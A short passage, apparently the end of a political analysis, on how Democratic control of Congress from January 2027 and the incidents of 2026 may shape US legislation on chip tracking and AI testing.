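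The next few months will provide better evidence about the effect of party control. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, while Trump remains president. If the chip-tracking provisions in the annual defence bill become law before then, Republicans will have restored part of what Trump revoked in 2025, this time as a measure against China. If Congress instead passes one of the three testing bills next year, the change of party and the incidents of 2026 will both be obvious explanations, and nobody will be able to separate their effects with confidence.
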